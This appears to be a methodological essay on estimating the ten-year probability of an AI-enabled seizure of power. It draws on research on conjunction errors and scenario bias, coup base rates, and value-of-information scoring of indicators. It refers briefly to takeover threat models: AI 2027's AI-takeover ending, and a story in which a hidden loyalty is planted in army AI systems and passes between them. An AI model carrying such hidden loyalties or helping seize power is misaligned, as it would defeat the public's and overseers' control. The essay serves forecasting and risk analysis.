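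Training in statistics helped somewhat. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several courses, 36% made the error on the rating-scale version of the Linda problem. But in tests where people saw only one of the two statements, as in Istanbul, those with advanced training did no better than beginners. Tversky and Kahneman think these tests are closer to real life, where an analyst rarely sees the short and long versions side by side. They caution that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the rates don't show how often people make them in ordinary forecasts.

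### Counting cases instead of giving percentages

The format of the question makes a large difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what share of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what share were both over 55 and had had one. How often students wrongly put the second figure higher depended on whether they were asked for percentages or numbers of men, and on whether they were first asked how many were over 55.

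| Question asks for | Also asks how many are over 55 | Students | Conjunction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | No | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages | Yes | 159 | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100 | No | 117 | 25% |
| Number of men out of 100 | Yes | 360 | 11% |

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many supposed biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, and agrees that many of the mental shortcuts Kahneman and Tversky proposed have weaknesses, but has less sympathy for Gigerenzer's attempt to overturn their findings. Both sides accept that asking for frequencies reduces the conjunction error, so an analyst can ask for them whichever side is right about the cause.

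For the example country, she could ask her experts to imagine 10,000 countries in the same position. With the invented figures from the conditional tree, all three conditions hold in 560 of them, and 56 of those have a seizure. Across all 10,000 there are 96 seizures. An expert who answered 56 for that group and then only 40 for the total would probably notice the mistake. The exercise makes it easier to see that one group of cases lies inside another, but it adds no evidence about how common seizures are, because the countries are imaginary.

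### Judging an outcome after picturing it

A story can also raise an estimate without adding any detail to the outcome. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, although their predictions of the team's record were no different.

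Earlier researchers thought that such effects came from explaining an event, because an explanation supplies causes. In Carroll's experiments, students who also explained the event gave the same answers as those who only imagined it. He concludes that an event feels more likely simply because it is easier to call to mind.

In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found that people who imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe later. Other researchers have found that imagining an event repeatedly strengthens the effect, so anyone who spends months writing about coups may come to overestimate how likely they are.

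These experiments used short exercises about ordinary events, and the football result suggests that the effect depends on the question. Direct evidence about a rare political event would be better. Still, their design points to a weakness in most work on AI-enabled seizures of power. Carroll had a different group imagine each result, and comparing the groups revealed the bias. Analysts who read only stories in which someone takes power have no such comparison to reveal the bias in their own estimates.

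### More detail in the description of an event

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler argue, as a general explanation for such results, that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. "Death by accident" and "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually give the second a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call listing the specific possibilities in this way "unpacking".

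In their model, each description has a certain support, s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose that, for some forecaster, "a seizure of power" has a support of 2 and "no seizure" has a support of 98. She would answer 2%. Now somebody replaces the first description with "a seizure by the head of state, by the army, by an AI company, or by anyone else". Each route reminds her of something, and the support rises to 4. Her answer becomes 4 / 102, or about 3.9%, although the event is the same. If the question also lists ways in which a seizure could fail to happen, and this raises the support for "no seizure" to 150, her answer drops to 4 / 154, or about 2.6%. (All these figures are invented.)

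A report can therefore raise its readers' estimates by listing many routes to a seizure while describing the alternative only as "no seizure". The higher estimate may still be the better one, since a list may remind people of real possibilities. But the analyst should describe both outcomes in similar detail.

The theory also implies that when people judge several possibilities one at a time, their answers will usually add up to more than the probability of the whole. Tversky and Koehler found that the excess is larger when people give probabilities than when they give frequencies, and larger when the evidence fits many of the possibilities. News of rapid AI progress is such evidence, because it makes a company coup, a military coup and a self-coup all seem more likely. A forecaster who judges them separately may raise each estimate without checking the total.

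When there are only two possibilities, such as a seizure and no seizure, the theory implies that their separately judged probabilities will add up to one. Idson, Krantz and colleagues dispute this in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. In their experiments, the totals were sometimes above one and sometimes below it. An analyst should therefore check the total even for a yes/no question, and shouldn't assume that the error is always in the same direction.

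### Experts whose probabilities added up to 158%

When the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine different futures, every outcome seemed more likely to them afterwards (Econlib, 2006). He was testing a claim scenario consultants often make, that imagining more futures cures overconfidence. The experts imagined futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%.

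The exercise also made their forecasts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the total of 158%, which is wrong whatever happens because the outcomes exclude one another. If Canada had broken up instead of staying together, the same exercise would have looked like a success.

Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who are more open-minded and usually forecast better. The exercise did the most harm to the forecasts of foxes who specialised in the topic, while hedgehogs avoided the error by dismissing the stranger possibilities. A panel on AI-enabled seizures of power would probably consist largely of open-minded specialists, so it would be especially vulnerable to the same error.

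Dividing every answer by the total makes the probabilities add up to one, but it doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose a panel reads several stories and then judges the example's scenarios one at a time. This table groups the scenarios by how many conditions hold, using invented judgements that also add up to 1.58.

| Conditions that hold | Matrix and maximum entropy | Judged one at a time | Divided by 1.58 |
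|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.056 | 0.20 | 0.127 |
| Two | 0.142 | 0.30 | 0.190 |
| One | 0.298 | 0.45 | 0.285 |
| None | 0.504 | 0.63 | 0.399 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Resulting chance of a seizure | 0.96% | 2.77% | 1.75% |

The rescaled probabilities add up to 100%, but the probability of a seizure is still almost twice what it was before the stories. The stories raised the most dramatic scenario most, so dividing every figure by the same number leaves it too high relative to the others. It is better to tell the panel how far its total exceeded 100% and ask which scenarios' probabilities should be lowered.

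### Staying close to the first story

Anchoring may also explain some conjunction errors. In the health survey, the students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of all the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked another group what share of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, the average answer was 59%. The two averages differ, so the students had evidently not just mistaken the first question for the second. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the share among older men comes to mind first and pulls the answer to the first question upwards.

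The same confusion could badly distort estimates in a conditional tree. In the example, the chance of a seizure is 10% if all three conditions hold, but the chance that all three hold and a seizure follows is only 0.56%. An expert who has just finished a story in which the conditions already hold has the 10% in mind. If she lowers that only to 5% for the whole path, her estimate will be about nine times too high.

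The story an analyst starts with can also influence which factors they choose. The three factors in the example come mainly from Forethought's pathways. Someone who had started with 80,000 Hours' account of companies growing rich from automation might have chosen the government's financial dependence on AI firms as a factor and left out the army. Checking the probabilities would not reveal the omission, because a factor that was left out has no probability.

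### What detailed AI stories are good for

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, shows how a story can make some of its assumptions stick in readers' minds. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as AI research becomes automated, then splits into two endings. In one, the developers race ahead and AI takes over, while in the other they slow down and people keep control.

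The scenario was presented as a best guess, but the most likely of many thousands of detailed paths can still have a probability well below 1%. Offering two endings is better than offering one, because readers have to picture both. But it also invites them to argue about which ending is more likely, when both depend on the same rapid progress in the first part. A reader who gives the endings 60% and 40% has left no probability for futures in which that progress never happens.

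Forethought's Reeves story is meant only to illustrate a mechanism, and 80,000 Hours attaches a warning to its Apex AI story. Such caveats may not do much to protect readers. Carroll's students knew they were only imagining a result, but imagining it still affected their predictions.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability, but they object to using them as the main way to judge how probable something is. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) cites Herman Kahn's argument that scenarios provide "ersatz experience" of situations with no clear precedent, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. A minister who has worked through the Reeves story may see for the first time that nobody in her government is responsible for checking whom the army's AI obeys. That gap is worth closing even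 if the story is very unlikely.

Experience of this kind doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Axios notes that many reports and war games had warned of a pandemic before COVID-19, and governments still struggled to respond. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining the two approaches, using scenarios to identify plausible futures and probability judgements to estimate how likely each one is. Tetlock's results with Canada suggest that the order of the two steps matters, and that forecasters need some protection against being swayed by the stories they have just read.

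### Checks an analyst can run

Every panel member writes down a probability for a seizure before reading any story, and again afterwards. Anyone whose estimate has changed must name the fact or argument that changed it and the number in the tree it affects. Suppose an expert goes from 1% to 3% after reading about Reeves, and explains that she hadn't realised a hidden loyalty could pass from one AI system to the next. She might then raise the chance of a seizure, given all three conditions, from 10% to 15%. In the example, this raises the total only from 0.96% to 1.24%. Unless she can name something else she learned, the rest of her increase probably comes from the vividness of the story.

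The experts judge each scenario separately, and the analyst adds up the probabilities to check that the total is close to one. In their scenario training, organisers of a large forecasting tournament similarly warned forecasters not to give mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability above one. Tversky and Kahneman point out that expressing every event as a sum of elementary, non-overlapping possibilities would prevent conjunction errors, but that this is often impractical. It is easy with eight scenarios, which is another reason to keep the number of factors small.

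**The analyst can give the short and long versions to different people.** Half the panel estimates the probability of a seizure of power, and the other half estimates the probability of a particular story that ends in one. If the second estimate is higher, at least one of them is wrong. A panel of a dozen will give noisier averages than Tversky and Kahneman's 115 forecasters, but the analyst can get more out of it by preparing six such pairs. One half of the panel sees the short version of the first three and the long version of the rest, and the other half sees the reverse. If a language model supplies some of the judgements, as in Ross and Ross's simulated panels, she can give it the two versions in separate sessions and repeat the test many times at little cost.

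An expert estimates the probability of the full story, then removes one detail at a time, making a new estimate after each deletion, until only the seizure of power remains. Each estimate must be at least as high as the one before it. The difference between the first and last estimates is the probability that the seizure happens in some way other than the original story.

**Writing the strongest story in which nobody seizes power** gives the panel its missing Ford group, but it is harder than it sounds. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour a plan's success over its failure, because success happens in one way while failure can happen in many ways that each look unlikely. With eight details at 80% each, the Reeves story fails 83% of the time, but it fails at the first detail, the most likely place, only 20% of the time. A story built on just one of these failures will be weak, so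 it works better to describe what would most likely happen instead at each step of the original. For example, an auditor might find the loyalty, the army might buy its robots from a rival, or Reeves might lose his job after an election.

This last check can overcorrect. According to support theory, describing the alternatives in more detail will lower almost anyone's estimate of a seizure, whether or not it was too high. The analyst should therefore give both sides about the same number of pages and ask some of the panel to read them in the opposite order. If the two orders lead to very different estimates, she should report both figures, because the gap shows how much the panel's answer depends on what it read last. She can then compare both with a historical base rate, which doesn't depend on how well either side is described.

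## Fitting the weights to historical base rates

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a chosen class of past cases. An AI-enabled seizure of power has no base rate of its own, but people have seized states by other means hundreds of times since 1945. An analyst can use those cases to correct the conditional tree, but she has to decide which cases to count and then which part of the tree they describe. In the example, the second decision determines whether the correction raises or lowers the total.

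### What the datasets count

Powell and Thyne count 491 attempts since 1950 by elites inside the state to unseat the sitting leader. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that 245 succeeded between 1950 and 2024, or about half. These totals are provisional. On August 29, 2026, Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger whose outcome they had not yet coded, and they expect to revise the data substantially in the following weeks.

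The largest register is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois. It lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. The register also grows for reasons other than new coups. The Cline Center added 94 events in January 2025 and 67 in February 2026, and 47 of the 67 came from checking a rival dataset, Colpus.

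Colpus is a dataset of coups since World War II, sorted by type. *Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced it because no global dataset recorded who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how their leaders were related to the ruling regime. An analyst can use these details to find the past coups most like the event she is forecasting.

These totals provide little information about sitting leaders who seize further power, even though the example's definition includes them. In Asia Times in December 2024, Chin and Wright counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coups. Goldsmith counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, but he includes unelected leaders. He also had to reconcile eight conflicting datasets.

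### How the choice of cases changes the rate

The definition of a coup alone can nearly double the number of successful coups in a dataset. The Cline Center lists 472 and Powell and Thyne list 245, and the few extra years in the Cline data can't explain a gap that large. The Cline Center's definition also covers efforts to displace the authorities at the top of a single branch of government, so a president shutting down the legislature can count as a coup.

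The base rate also depends on the period. Aya and Tucker (2026), in *Political Fragility*, use Powell and Thyne's data for 1970 to 2023 only, and find 308 attempts and 148 successes, or 2.7 successes a year. The other 97 or so successes fall in 21 years, nearly all of them in the 1950s and 1960s, which is 4.6 a year in a world with fewer independent countries. Self-coups have become more frequent. A third of the 46 attempts by elected leaders took place in the decade before Chin and Wright wrote, so the rate rose from about one every two years to three every two years. Some of that increase reflects the larger number of democracies. The example needs to include both kinds of coup, because an analyst who counted only ordinary coups since 1990 would conclude that the danger is fading, while one who counted only self-coups would conclude that it is growing.

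Counts become rates only when the analyst divides them by the number of country-years, one for each country in each year. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, do this with the Cline data for 1950 to 2021. Of 10,764 country-years, 463 had a failed coup and 376 a successful one, so the success rate per attempt was 45% and the yearly chance of a successful coup was 3.5%. The chance over ten years follows from the yearly rate r:

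1 − (1 − r)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.965¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

Aya and Tucker's data cover 213 countries over 54 years, which is at most 11,502 country-years. There was a successful coup in 130 of those country-years, so the rate is at least 1.1% per country per year, or 11% over ten years.

The formula assumes that every country faces the same risk each year, but Aya and Tucker note that coups cluster in certain countries and periods. In Baker and colleagues' data, the regime had lasted 5.7 years on average in years with a successful coup, and 16.9 years in years without a coup. An LSE student project, *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, modelled 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. A coup in the previous five years was associated with a predicted risk about ten percentage points higher, and the best predictor by a wide margin was how much influence the army already had over the government. The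 project also reports that over 90% of coups have taken place under non-democratic governments.

Neither 30% nor 11% is therefore a sensible starting point for an established democracy. A narrower reference class is more relevant but contains fewer cases. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians only a small number. A class limited to company heads in rich democracies would have no cases at all, so its rate of zero would be uninformative.

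### Established democracies

The historical record contains almost no breakdowns of old, rich democracies. An analysis in Good Authority reports that no democracy has failed with income per head above $22,000 or after surviving for 65 years. Its model estimates that the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States reached almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century and has been much lower since. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, likewise concludes from historical data that a breakdown in the United States is extremely improbable. A 2021 draft of the same paper, *Is democracy in danger?*, adds that the estimated US risk is far lower than in any democracy that has failed.

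Age cutoffs like 65 years make the record look safer than it is, because a cutoff set just past the age of the oldest democracy that failed will have no failures beyond it, whatever the real risk. It is better to choose the reference class before looking at the outcomes. The blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* pools all the years after a democracy turns 50 and finds no backsliding in 1,076 such years, though the cutoff of 50 was chosen after seeing that the rate no longer changed beyond it. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero cases in that many years is compatible with any risk up to about 0.28% a year, or 2.7% per decade, so it is a weak basis for a precise figure.

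| Cases | Successful coups or breakdowns | Per year | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, 1950–2021 (Baker and colleagues) | 376 in 10,764 country-years | 3.5% | 30% |
| All countries, 1970–2023 (Aya and Tucker) | 130 in at most 11,502 country-years | At least 1.1% | At least 11% |
| Democracies over 50 years old (*Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*) | 0 in 1,076 country-years | 0 to 0.28% | 0 to 2.7% |

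Failed attempts are somewhat less rare, but a table of democratic breakdowns omits them. The Cline Center codes the events of January 6, 2021 in the United States as both a dissident coup and an auto-coup, its term for a self-coup. Chin and Wright also list Donald Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the 2020 election as a self-coup attempt, whereas Powell and Thyne's definition excludes anything a sitting leader does to stay in office. South Korea's democracy was 37 years old when President Yoon declared martial law. The German research institute GIGA argues that he failed only because opposition parties and civil society reacted quickly and together, and that a less amateurish attempt might have made him an elected dictator.

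An analyst also has to adjust for differences between the historical outcomes and the one she is forecasting. Democratic breakdown includes takeovers by mass parties, which the example's definition excludes. Powell and Thyne's successful coups include juntas that lasted eight days, but the example requires ninety days in power. Suppose that after these adjustments she settles on 0.5% per decade, or about one seizure of power in 2,000 country-years. This figure is invented, and many others would fit the historical record equally well. The example's numbers in the rest of this section are also invented.

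### The branch that history describes

The countries in these datasets had human soldiers and police. No AI project was far ahead of its rivals, and no government depended on AI whose loyalties outsiders couldn't check. The historical rate therefore estimates the chance of a seizure in only one of the eight scenarios, the one where Lead, Automated force and Unchecked loyalty are all absent.

P(seizure) = P(none) × P(seizure | none) + P(at least one) × P(seizure | at least one)

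The analyst can estimate the second quantity on the right, P(seizure | none), from history, and should set it to 0.5%. In the tree she had given it 0.05%, apparently because she set the success rate too low. She put the chance of an attempt at 1% and the chance that it would succeed at 5%, but about half of all recorded coup attempts succeed. Keeping the 1% and raising the success rate to 50% gives 0.5%.

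She may have been picturing an average officer or politician, who would fail. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that people launch a coup as soon as its prospects justify the risk of hanging. On this account, a success rate near one half reflects how much risk plotters will accept, not how strong regimes are. A stable regime would face fewer attempts, but about half of them would still succeed. That rate may be too high for established democracies, since Yoon and Trump both failed. If only one attempt in five succeeds there, a 0.5% chance of a successful coup implies a 2.5% chance of an attempt.

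The analyst also has to revise the tree's 0.3% chance of a seizure when one condition holds, because it is now lower than the chance when none does. Leaving it unchanged would mean claiming that a dominant AI project, or an army of machines, makes a country safer. That might be defensible for some combinations, since officers who want to stage an old-fashioned coup could find it harder to win over machines that outsiders can check than to win over soldiers. But she chose the three factors because she thinks they raise the risk.

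A simple way to do this is to assume that the ordinary routes to power stay open when a condition arises, and that AI adds new ones. She then adds the historical 0.5% to her earlier figures for one and two conditions. She keeps her 10% figure for all three conditions, because half a percentage point is small compared with her uncertainty about that figure.

| Conditions that hold | Probability | First chance of a seizure | Revised chance | Contribution to the total | Share of the total |
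|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.056 | 10% | 10% | 0.560% | 40% |
| Two | 0.142 | 2% | 2.5% | 0.355% | 25% |
| One | 0.298 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.238% | 17% |
| None | 0.504 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.252% | 18% |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.96% | **1.4%** | 1.405% | 100% |

The correction raises the total from 0.96% to 1.4% over ten years. The historical rate is lower than the tree's original total, but it raised the total because it is much higher than the tree's figure for the branch it describes. The scenario with all three conditions now accounts for 40% of the risk instead of 58%, so a government that guards only against that scenario would miss most of the risk.

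The total depends heavily on the historical rate. If h is that rate in per cent per decade, and the analyst revises the other branches in the same way, then

P(seizure) ≈ 0.93% + 0.94 × h

A rate of 0.1% gives a total of 1.0%, and a rate of 1% gives 1.9%. A rate of 2.7%, the highest compatible with the 1,076 uneventful years, gives 3.5%. Two analysts who agree about everything concerning AI could therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of three or more because they chose different past cases. Reporting the total for at least two classes of past cases is worthwhile.

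The example's definition counts a seizure only if AI does a substantial part of the work, but AI did none of the work in past coups. The example therefore assumes that by the 2030s any group that seizes a government will use AI for jobs that officials or soldiers did in 2026. If only half of ordinary seizures would meet that condition, h should be 0.25%, and the total falls to about 1.2%.

### Averaging history with the total

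Many forecasters would handle the base rate differently. They would treat the tree's 0.96% and the historical 0.5% as two estimates of the risk and settle somewhere between them. A common method is to average the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p):

ln(0.0096 / 0.9904) ≈ −4.64 and ln(0.005 / 0.995) ≈ −5.29

The average is −4.96, which converts back to 0.69%. But averaging these figures is a mistake, because the 0.96% is a chance across all eight scenarios and the 0.5% is a chance in only one of them. The traveller would make the same mistake if she averaged her overall risk of missing her flight with her risk when the road is clear.

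In the compromise estimate of 0.69%, the branch with no conditions has a probability of 0.504, so it contributes 0.25 percentage points at the historical rate. The other seven scenarios must contribute the remaining 0.44, which gives them an average chance of a seizure of about 0.9%, down from 1.9% in the first tree. The compromise therefore halves the analyst's estimate for countries with dominant AI projects, automated armies or AI that nobody can check, using a historical record that includes no such countries.

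Averaging is right when she doubts that the factors matter at all. Perhaps established democracies are safe for reasons that have nothing to do with who carries the guns, such as voters, courts and habits of compromise. On that view the chance of a seizure is 0.5% in every scenario, so it is also 0.5% overall. She now has two answers to one question: 1.4% if the factors work as she thinks, and 0.5% if they make no difference. With equal weight on each,

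0.5 × 1.4% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.95%.

The result is almost the same as the first total of 0.96%, but only by coincidence. In the first tree, the chance was negligible in the branch where nothing new happens and 10% in the branch with all three conditions. In the average, these chances are 0.5% and 5.25%.

Here she takes the ordinary average instead of averaging the log-odds, which would give 0.84%, because the ordinary average matches the overall rate of seizures. If the factors matter in 5,000 of 10,000 countries, those 5,000 have 70 seizures and the other 5,000 have 25, for a total of 95 in 10,000, or 0.95%. She used the same rule to combine her two views about Lead.

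The choice of method matters more when the views are further apart. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.01% is about 5%, while the log-odds average is 0.33%. If there is an even chance that 10% is correct, the risk is at least 5%, so the log-odds average is far too low. Log-odds averaging is better suited to a panel whose members have all estimated the same total from different evidence. A member who answers 0.01% may know something that justifies the extra confidence, and an ordinary average would almost ignore her estimate.

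### How much weight history deserves

Each tenth of the weight that the analyst moves from the tree to the sceptical view lowers the total by 0.09 percentage points. If she is 90% sure that the factors make no difference, she still arrives at 0.59%. The example's total stays between 0.5% and 1.4% whatever weight she chooses, so she should not spend more effort on the weight than on the historical rate.

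Relying heavily on past cases is often called taking the outside view. People who judge a case by its particulars tend to find their own story convincing, and the last section described how much a vivid story can inflate an estimate. A count of past cases is immune to that bias, and it also reflects obstacles that forecasters don't think of. *Why Democracies Survive* examines breakdown and survival from 1920 to 2019, a period that included a depression, a world war and several revolutions in communications and weapons. It concludes that affluent democracies remain very likely to endure, unless their wealth comes from oil or minerals. Anyone who expects AI to bring down such democracies when those earlier shocks did not has to explain what is different about AI.

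The steady success rate of coups is weaker evidence for the outside view than it seems. Baker and colleagues find that the rate has hardly changed in seventy years, although armies now have entirely different equipment. But if Capozza is right, it would stay near one half even if a new technology made seizing power much easier, because more people would then try. An analyst should therefore look at the rate of attempts, which has fallen a good deal since the Cold War. The number of successful coups in the 1960s would be a poor guide to the 2010s.

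Political scientists also disagree about whether the record was reassuring. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, points out that studies from the era of coups found wealthy and old democracies the most resilient, yet democracy has eroded in the United States. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, more historical theories would have warned of this. Neither article refutes Treisman, because erosion is not breakdown, but they show that a threat can take a new form that statistics on the old one don't capture. Statistical models can also fail under new conditions, as the LSE students' did when they missed both the attack on the US Capitol in 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023.

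The most important objection to the outside view is Forethought's argument that past coups depended on human supporters, whom AI could replace. GIGA reports a scholarly consensus that a self-coup succeeds only with at least the tacit support of the security forces. If their possible refusal kept the rate down, the rate is weak evidence about a country where AI has replaced everyone who could refuse.

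This objection is strong, but only in some scenarios. When people still staff the army and police, plotters need them as much as ever, so the historical rate still applies. When machines do much of the work and nobody outside a small group can tell whose orders they follow, that need is mostly gone. A scenario where one project has a dominant lead but the other two conditions are absent falls in between, because the project might help a plotter plan but could not supply him with troops. It therefore makes more sense to decide how far to trust history in each scenario than to choose one weight for the whole tree.

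Suppose the analyst gives her own figures a weight of 0.5 when one condition holds, 0.7 when two do and 0.9 when all three do, and gives the remaining weight to the historical rate of 0.5%. The chances of a seizure become 0.65%, 1.9% and 9.05%, and the total is 1.2%. The sceptic's doubt has the most effect where the mechanism is least clear and little effect on the scenario where Forethought's argument is most direct. The example keeps the original total of 1.4%, which gives the tree full weight, so that later changes to it are easy to follow.

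Part of the objection may also apply to the branch with no conditions. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, argues that such systems already reduce the number of people a group needs to cause targeted disruption. Disrupting a government is much easier than holding it for ninety days, so this argument supports at most a small increase in the 0.5%. An analyst who makes that increase should apply it openly to this branch rather than hide it in the weight she gives to history.

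A better test of the objection would look at past rulers who had already reduced their dependence on ordinary soldiers. Many rulers have set up institutions to protect themselves against coups, and Baker and colleagues include an index of these protections in their data. The index averages nearly the same in years without a coup (1.75), with a failed coup (1.67) and with a successful one (1.72). But rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to build such protection, so the averages can't show whether it works. They also concern coups against leaders. For the example, it would be more useful to compare how often elected leaders with and without a personally loyal force tried to stay in power illegally. Chin and Wright's 46 cases are a place to start. If leaders with such forces attempted self-coups much more often, the analyst could put more weight on Automated force and Unchecked loyalty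 without relying on speculation about machines.

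## Choosing indicators, updating and reporting

After the correction for past coups, the example's total probability of a seizure of power is 1.4% over ten years. Nobody will know until the end of 2036 whether one takes place, but an analyst can update the estimate sooner by following indicators. An indicator is an observable event that is settled before the outcome and should change the outcome's probability. She can follow only a few, so she has to compare them before she knows how they will turn out. All the example's figures in this section are invented.

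### What an answer is worth

The value of information of a question is how much the analyst expects the answer to change her forecast, allowing for how likely each answer is. Suppose she could learn today whether Automated force will hold. Of the total of 1.405%, the four scenarios with Automated force contribute 0.808 percentage points, and the other four contribute 0.598. Dividing each by the probability of its scenarios gives the forecast after each answer:

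0.808 / 0.20 = 4.0% if it holds, and 0.598 / 0.80 = 0.75% if it doesn't.

Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures average 1.4% again. They have to, because if she expected the answer to raise her forecast on average, she should raise it now. Upward and downward shifts therefore cancel, and to measure their size she can square them first:

0.20 × (4.04 − 1.41)² + 0.80 × (0.75 − 1.41)² ≈ 1.73 squared percentage points

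| Factor | Total if it holds | Total if it doesn't | Expected squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated force | 4.0% | 0.75% | 1.73 |
| Unchecked loyalty | 3.6% | 0.68% | 1.60 |
| Lead | 3.1% | 0.69% | 1.19 |

A dramatic event can score far lower than any of these. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that police discover next year that a company head has planted a hidden loyalty in the army's systems, and that this would raise the total risk to 15%. The expected squared shift is about 0.001 × 13.6², or 0.185, roughly a ninth of the value for Automated force. The score is low because the discovery almost certainly won't happen, and she would learn almost nothing from its absence. Only about 1% of the total risk lies in futures that contain the discovery, compared with 57% in futures that contain Automated force.

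An informative question can also make no difference to a decision. The safeguard in the earlier example was worth buying if the risk exceeded 0.1%. Every answer in the table leaves the total at 0.68% or higher, so a government deciding only about that safeguard has no reason to wait for any of them.

### The main test of the method

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether structured interviews produce more informative questions than the ones forecasters already use. It concerned human extinction caused by AI before 2100, so its scores don't carry over to seizures of power.

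The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change their estimate of the risk. A writing team turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of the 75, and later around 20 minutes on each question in a much shorter list.

For each forecaster, let p be the probability of extinction, q the probability that the indicator event happens, and p₁ and p₀ the probability of extinction if it does and if it doesn't. The study's formula is

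VOI = q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p),

where D(a, b) = a log(a / b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a) / (1 − b)). D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability has moved from another. McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the most that anyone could learn, which is the value of being told whether extinction will happen. The score is then the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove.

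They compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those settled between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The ninefold result is encouraging, but the baseline was weak. People on forecasting platforms mostly choose questions that interest them, without trying to find good indicators of extinction. The same eight superforecasters had helped to filter the 75 questions, so the test partly compared a preselected list with an unselected one. In a harder test, capable question writers would try to find informative questions without the interviews.

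The question closest to power concentration was called "administrative disempowerment". It covers several ways AI systems might shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, such as keeping at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for a year. It scored 3.55%, the highest of the questions for 2030.

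Most of that score came from one forecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this forecaster's extinction risk came from futures in which the event happens (0.005 × 10% = 0.05%), so the question scored 25%. The other seven forecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%. A very unlikely indicator can therefore rank high if much of the risk depends on it.

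The ranking can also depend on the formula. Under the study's measure, Automated force and Unchecked loyalty would each remove about 6.5% of the uncertainty in the example, and Lead 5.2%, so the gap between the first two almost disappears. If the discovery of the planted loyalty raised the total to 50% instead of 15%, its expected squared shift would be 2.4, the highest of all, but it would remove only 2.0% of the uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) note in *CruxBench* that such measures are not interchangeable. An analyst can calculate both and keep any indicator that does well on either.

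### Cost, limits and later tests

McCaslin and colleagues call the labour required a primary limitation. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards, and the researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. They also note that the sample was tiny and that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts or at forecasts decades ahead. Many forecasters at first gave answers that broke the laws of probability. The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. The researchers propose asking the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve.

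Since August 2024, the Metaculus question series *Conditional Trees* (2024) has let anyone forecast the extinction question and four of the best indicators.

Dai and colleagues measured actual changes of belief using prices on Polymarket, a betting site. Eight language models each proposed one indicator for each of 293 Polymarket questions, and the researchers compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after the answer became known. Three leading models of early 2026 only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing, and the weaker ones were indistinguishable from it. More capable models scored higher, so newer ones may improve on this. However, the method needs a busy market, and a market on a 1% event ten years away would have few traders and little price movement.

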